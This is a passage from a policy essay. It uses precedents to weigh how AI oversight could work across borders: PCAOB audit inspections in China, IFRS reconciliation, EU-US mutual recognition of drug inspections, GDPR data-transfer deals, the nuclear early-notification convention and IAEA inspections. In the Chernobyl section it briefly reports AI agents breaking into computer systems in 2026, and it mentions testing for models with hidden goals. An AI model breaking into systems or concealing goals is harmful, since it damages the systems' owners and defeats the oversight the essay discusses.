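Investors can't check a company's accounts themselves, so they rely on auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those auditors, including foreign firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities obstructed its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong for over a decade. China Briefing's *US Audit Breakthrough May Prevent Chinese Company Delistings* explains that Chinese law prohibited companies from giving the PCAOB potentially sensitive information, on national security grounds.

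Congress pressed China to allow full inspections through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that Chinese authorities were blocking full inspections of audit firms, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would ban trading in the companies those firms audited. Congress later cut the three years to two. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group, notes that the PCAOB could in principle make a finding against a whole jurisdiction even if a regulator had blocked access only to one auditor's work on one company.

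Beijing signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, 20 months after the law passed. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its inspectors would see complete audit papers and could interview anyone involved. Intelligize's *U.S. and China Finally Have an Audit Agreement, or Do They?* reports that days before the signing, five of China's largest state-run companies had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have kept some sensitive audits from the inspectors, although the board later inspected audits of other large state-owned companies.

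More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They checked eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB reported that the Chinese authorities handed over everything its inspectors asked for, without redactions. In seven of the eight audits, the inspectors concluded that the auditor hadn't obtained enough evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls. The PCAOB called the firms' rates of deficient audits unacceptable, but said it had found similar problems in first inspections elsewhere. Rappler (2023) estimates that the access saved roughly 200 companies from possible delisting.

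In July 2025 the board also permanently barred a small Hong Kong audit firm and fined it $75,000 over its audits of three companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). One was Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain. Its admission in 2020 that staff had invented sales helped build support for the delisting law.

The claim of complete access comes mainly from the PCAOB, which had an interest in showing that its leverage had worked. American officials have since become more doubtful. In February, Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) reported that SEC chair Paul Atkins had told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The inspections have continued, and in October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched some in Shanghai and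 met senior Chinese officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that the American side promised not to lower its standards in China.

AI regulators could inspect evaluators' records, much as the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, reads auditors' working papers but doesn't inspect the companies themselves. A foreign authority could read an evaluator's records of its tests of a Chinese model, without getting access to the model's weights. China would first need evaluators who test for severe risks and keep such records, because its current assessors deal mainly with content.

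That leverage would be harder to reproduce in AI. Many Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, so Beijing had a lot to lose from a trading ban. But Washington is already removing DeepSeek from government systems and accusing Moonshot of theft, so a Chinese AI developer might doubt that more disclosure would win it American customers. The EU can threaten to keep a model off its market, but that threat matters less to a developer that sells little there.

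### Two sets of accounting rules

A company's reported profit depends partly on the rules its accountants follow. Most of the world uses International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London writes. Under IFRS, a company spreads some of the costs of developing a product over several years. Under American rules, it usually has to count them all at once. Suppose a French carmaker spends €100 million developing a new engine and must spread the cost evenly over ten years under IFRS. Its first-year profit would be €90 million higher than under American rules.

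A French company listed in New York had to restate its main results under American rules and explain the differences, which accountants call reconciliation. The SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* dropped this requirement for foreign companies that use IFRS. The SEC proposed the change in July 2007, approved it in November, and put it into force the following March.

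The quick decision followed about five years of preparation. The American and international standards boards had agreed in 2002 to narrow the differences between their rules, and the EU had required its listed companies to use IFRS since 2005. The EU also had some leverage, because it could have made American companies listed in Europe restate their accounts.

Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Adopts Rules Eliminating US GAAP Reconciliation for IFRS Financial Statements* explains that the SEC would accept only IFRS as the IASB issued it, not the EU's version. The EU's version gave companies more flexibility in accounting for hedges, which are contracts that protect against changes in prices or interest rates. According to Mondaq, companies that already used this flexibility in their American filings got a two-year transition, but had to show how their figures differed from those under the IASB's version.

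The SEC hoped that accepting foreign companies' accounts would encourage the use of IFRS as a uniform global standard, according to Troutman's *GAAP Reconciliation Eliminated for IFRS Financial Statements*. It never required American companies to switch to IFRS. The SEC's staff reported in 2012 that most participants in American markets opposed giving IFRS direct authority in the United States.

China also kept its own rulebook, but moved it much closer to IFRS. The finance ministry issued new standards in 2006, and listed companies began using them in 2007. Some differences remain. If a company writes down a factory and its value later recovers, IFRS can require the company to reverse the write-down, but the Chinese standards forbid this. The EU nevertheless accepted Chinese standards as equivalent to IFRS in 2012.

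The American rule has lasted 18 years, though it is less certain to keep applying to some Chinese companies. Fox Business' *SEC Chairman Paul Atkins says agency tightening scrutiny of Chinese firms* reports that the SEC is reconsidering exemptions that let foreign companies follow their home countries' rules. One reason is the number of companies that operate in China but list mainly in the United States.

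Governments could accept each other's AI reports in the same way without giving up their own rules. California's legislature could let a developer submit its European model report in place of a Californian one, if the developer published enough of it. At first, the developer could attach a short reconciliation showing where the two laws define an incident or a catastrophic risk differently, and California could stop requiring this once it trusted the European report. Like the SEC, California would have to state exactly which version of the Code it accepted, or a later European revision could change the information Californians received.

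Reconciliation is much easier in accounting, however, because every item in both sets of accounts is an amount of money. Accountants can convert a profit under one set of rules into a profit under the other and check the arithmetic. For frontier AI, reconciliation would work for training compute, deadlines and the facts of an incident, but not yet for most conclusions about risk, because nobody can convert one developer's "moderate" cyber risk into another's.

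### How medicine inspectors learned to trust each other

The EU and the United States both inspect medicine factories for good manufacturing practice, the hygiene, equipment and record-keeping that keep medicines safe and consistent. For decades, a factory that sold to both could expect two sets of inspectors. The two sides agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but the EU's medicines agency says they never fully implemented the agreement (EMA, 2023). According to *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found that some European countries' inspection systems weren't comparable to its own, while the EU insisted on one agreement for all its members.

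They solved this by assessing the inspectorates. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to recognise foreign authorities that could meet American requirements, and the FDA began this work with the EU in May 2014. The EU already had a programme in which auditors from two countries examine the inspectorate of a third, and it invited the FDA to watch. The FDA first observed British and Norwegian auditors examining Sweden's inspectorate, and had attended 13 more audits by March 2017.

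The FDA then judged each country separately. EU law sets the general requirements, but the FDA explains that national authorities have some discretion in applying them. The European Commission assessed the FDA's inspections and found them equivalent to the EU's. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA recognised its first eight European authorities a month later. The revised agreement took effect on 1 November 2017, and the FDA finished its assessments for human medicines with Slovakia on 11 July 2019.

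The FDA could trust a foreign authority for some kinds of inspection and not others. In January 2023, the FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* listed Slovakia as capable of inspecting only certain factories that make active ingredients for oral medicines. The FDA recognised Malta's authority, but not for sterile drugs or biological products. The United States and the EU left human blood and tissues out of the agreement and postponed a decision on vaccines.

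The EU and the FDA extended the agreement to veterinary medicines in 2023, and FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists 18 recognised authorities for veterinary medicines and all 27 for human medicines. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries after assessing each case (EMA, 2026). Each side still reserves the right to inspect factories in the other's territory.

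The AI Office and the American testing centre, CAISI, could start in the same way. Each could send officials to watch the other test a model, see how the testers choose questions and record failures, and then decide which results to trust. Each could also accept only some kinds of results. The AI Office might accept CAISI's results on cyberattacks, where both can see whether an attack worked, long before it accepted a finding that a model had no hidden goals.

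But the medicines regulators had inspected factories for decades before they tried this, whereas the AI Office's evaluation unit is small and new, and CAISI depends on companies' consent. Even with mature inspectorates, the assessments for human medicines took just over five years from the start of joint work. At that pace, if the EU and the United States began in January 2027, they would finish in early 2032, and the models they had practised on would be long out of date. They would probably have to recognise a testing team and its general methods rather than a list of approved tests, which would soon be obsolete.

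### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has influenced laws beyond Europe, including China's Personal Information Protection Law. Like the GDPR, the Chinese law covers some foreign companies that handle data about people in China. It gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, and allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover, compared with 4% in the EU. China adopted it in 2021, five years after the EU adopted the GDPR. No treaty required China to do so, so the law is a good example of the Brussels effect.

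Similar wording has not led the EU to trust China with Europeans' data. The GDPR lets personal data flow freely to a country only if the Commission finds that the country protects it well enough, and the Commission has never found this of China. Chinese legislators added rules of their own, including security assessments by the CAC before companies can send some kinds of data abroad. Companies also need official permission to give foreign courts or law enforcement agencies personal data stored in China.

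The EU has made three such findings for the United States, and its Court of Justice has struck down two of them. The first, Safe Harbor, lasted from 2000 to 2015, and its successor, Privacy Shield, from 2016 to 2020. The court found that American surveillance practices didn't meet EU privacy standards or give Europeans adequate means of redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

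The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. American companies that join promise to follow its privacy rules, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against them if they don't. To answer the court's objections, President Biden issued an order limiting surveillance, and the US government created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The framework has more than 3,700 participants, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

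The framework was still in force in late November 2026. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French politician. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the judges rejected some of his arguments because American protection only had to be "substantially equivalent" to the EU's, not identical. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which hasn't yet ruled, and Schrems is preparing another case.

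Many of the American safeguards depend on the president. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, writes that the limits on surveillance come from an executive order, which a president can revoke without Congress. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three of the five members of the board that reviews the surveillance safeguards. Satish (2026), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, says this left the board without a quorum and disrupted its work, including its annual review. The Supreme Court has since upheld Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. In July, Europe's data protection authorities asked the Commission to review the framework in light of that ruling. Duball reports, however, that officials from both sides told a privacy conference they saw no threat to the framework's core functions.

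An agreement to exchange confidential AI reports could break down in a similar way. The AI Act allows the Commission to share such reports with foreign regulators only if they guarantee adequate confidentiality. If the American guarantee were an executive order, a president could weaken it, and a company could then immediately ask EU judges to stop the exchange. A guarantee in an act of Congress would be safer. The legal risk is smaller than with personal data, because a report on a model's weaknesses needn't contain information about private individuals, and far fewer people would have grounds to sue.

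When the court struck down Privacy Shield, many companies fell back on standard contracts that the Commission had approved and kept sending data. An AI developer could likewise keep reporting to each regulator separately if an exchange between regulators collapsed, as long as each jurisdiction's own law required the report.

### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over the summer and adopted it on 26 September. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that day, and it took effect a month later.

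The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The government must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, of what happened, when and where. It then supplies other details as they become available, such as the likely cause, the amount of radiation, the weather and the measures it is taking to protect people. Each member also names a contact point that other governments can reach at any hour.

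The negotiators moved quickly partly because they asked little of governments. Governments don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may. The convention has no inspectors or fines, so compliance depends heavily on each government's good faith. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied that an accident there had caused it. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the convention didn't apply.

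Much of the convention would suit AI incidents. A similar agreement would have required someone to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and permanent contact points would fill one of the gaps in the US–China AI incident channel. The list of facts to report would need only small changes, to cover the model and its access to other systems instead of the reactor and the weather. The exemption for nuclear weapons suggests that governments would insist on excluding military AI.

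An AI incident would be easier for a government to hide than a nuclear accident, because neighbouring countries can measure radiation. The Soviet government couldn't keep Chernobyl secret once Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the owner may not notice, or may mistake it for an ordinary hacker.

AI also hasn't had a disaster like Chernobyl. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed governments enough for the United States and China to announce their channel about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But the two countries didn't define an incident, and public pressure to do so is much weaker than it was after Chernobyl, which killed people and spread fallout over much of Europe.

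### The IAEA's inspectors

People who propose an IAEA for AI, as Sam Altman did in July 2026, are often thinking of its inspectors. The agency has existed since 1957, but most of its power to inspect comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Treaty members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors check the declarations with visits, cameras, seals and samples. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, much as Altman's proposed forum would offer access to AI.

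Even this system has missed serious violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared sites. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement for wider access, but each country decides whether to sign one. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty a few weeks later.

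The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest for the United States and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states and doesn't oblige them to accept inspections. Both let the International Atomic Energy Agency into some civilian facilities, but they chose which ones to offer. A similar agency for frontier AI would have to inspect mainly American and Chinese companies, so it would need these two governments to accept more than they have accepted for nuclear material.

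Its inspectors would also have less to measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can compare the amount in a store with the recorded amount. They could detect stolen plutonium as a shortfall, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the records would still match. Inspectors could count chips, which are physical objects like fuel rods, but they couldn't learn from the count whether a developer had reported its test results honestly.
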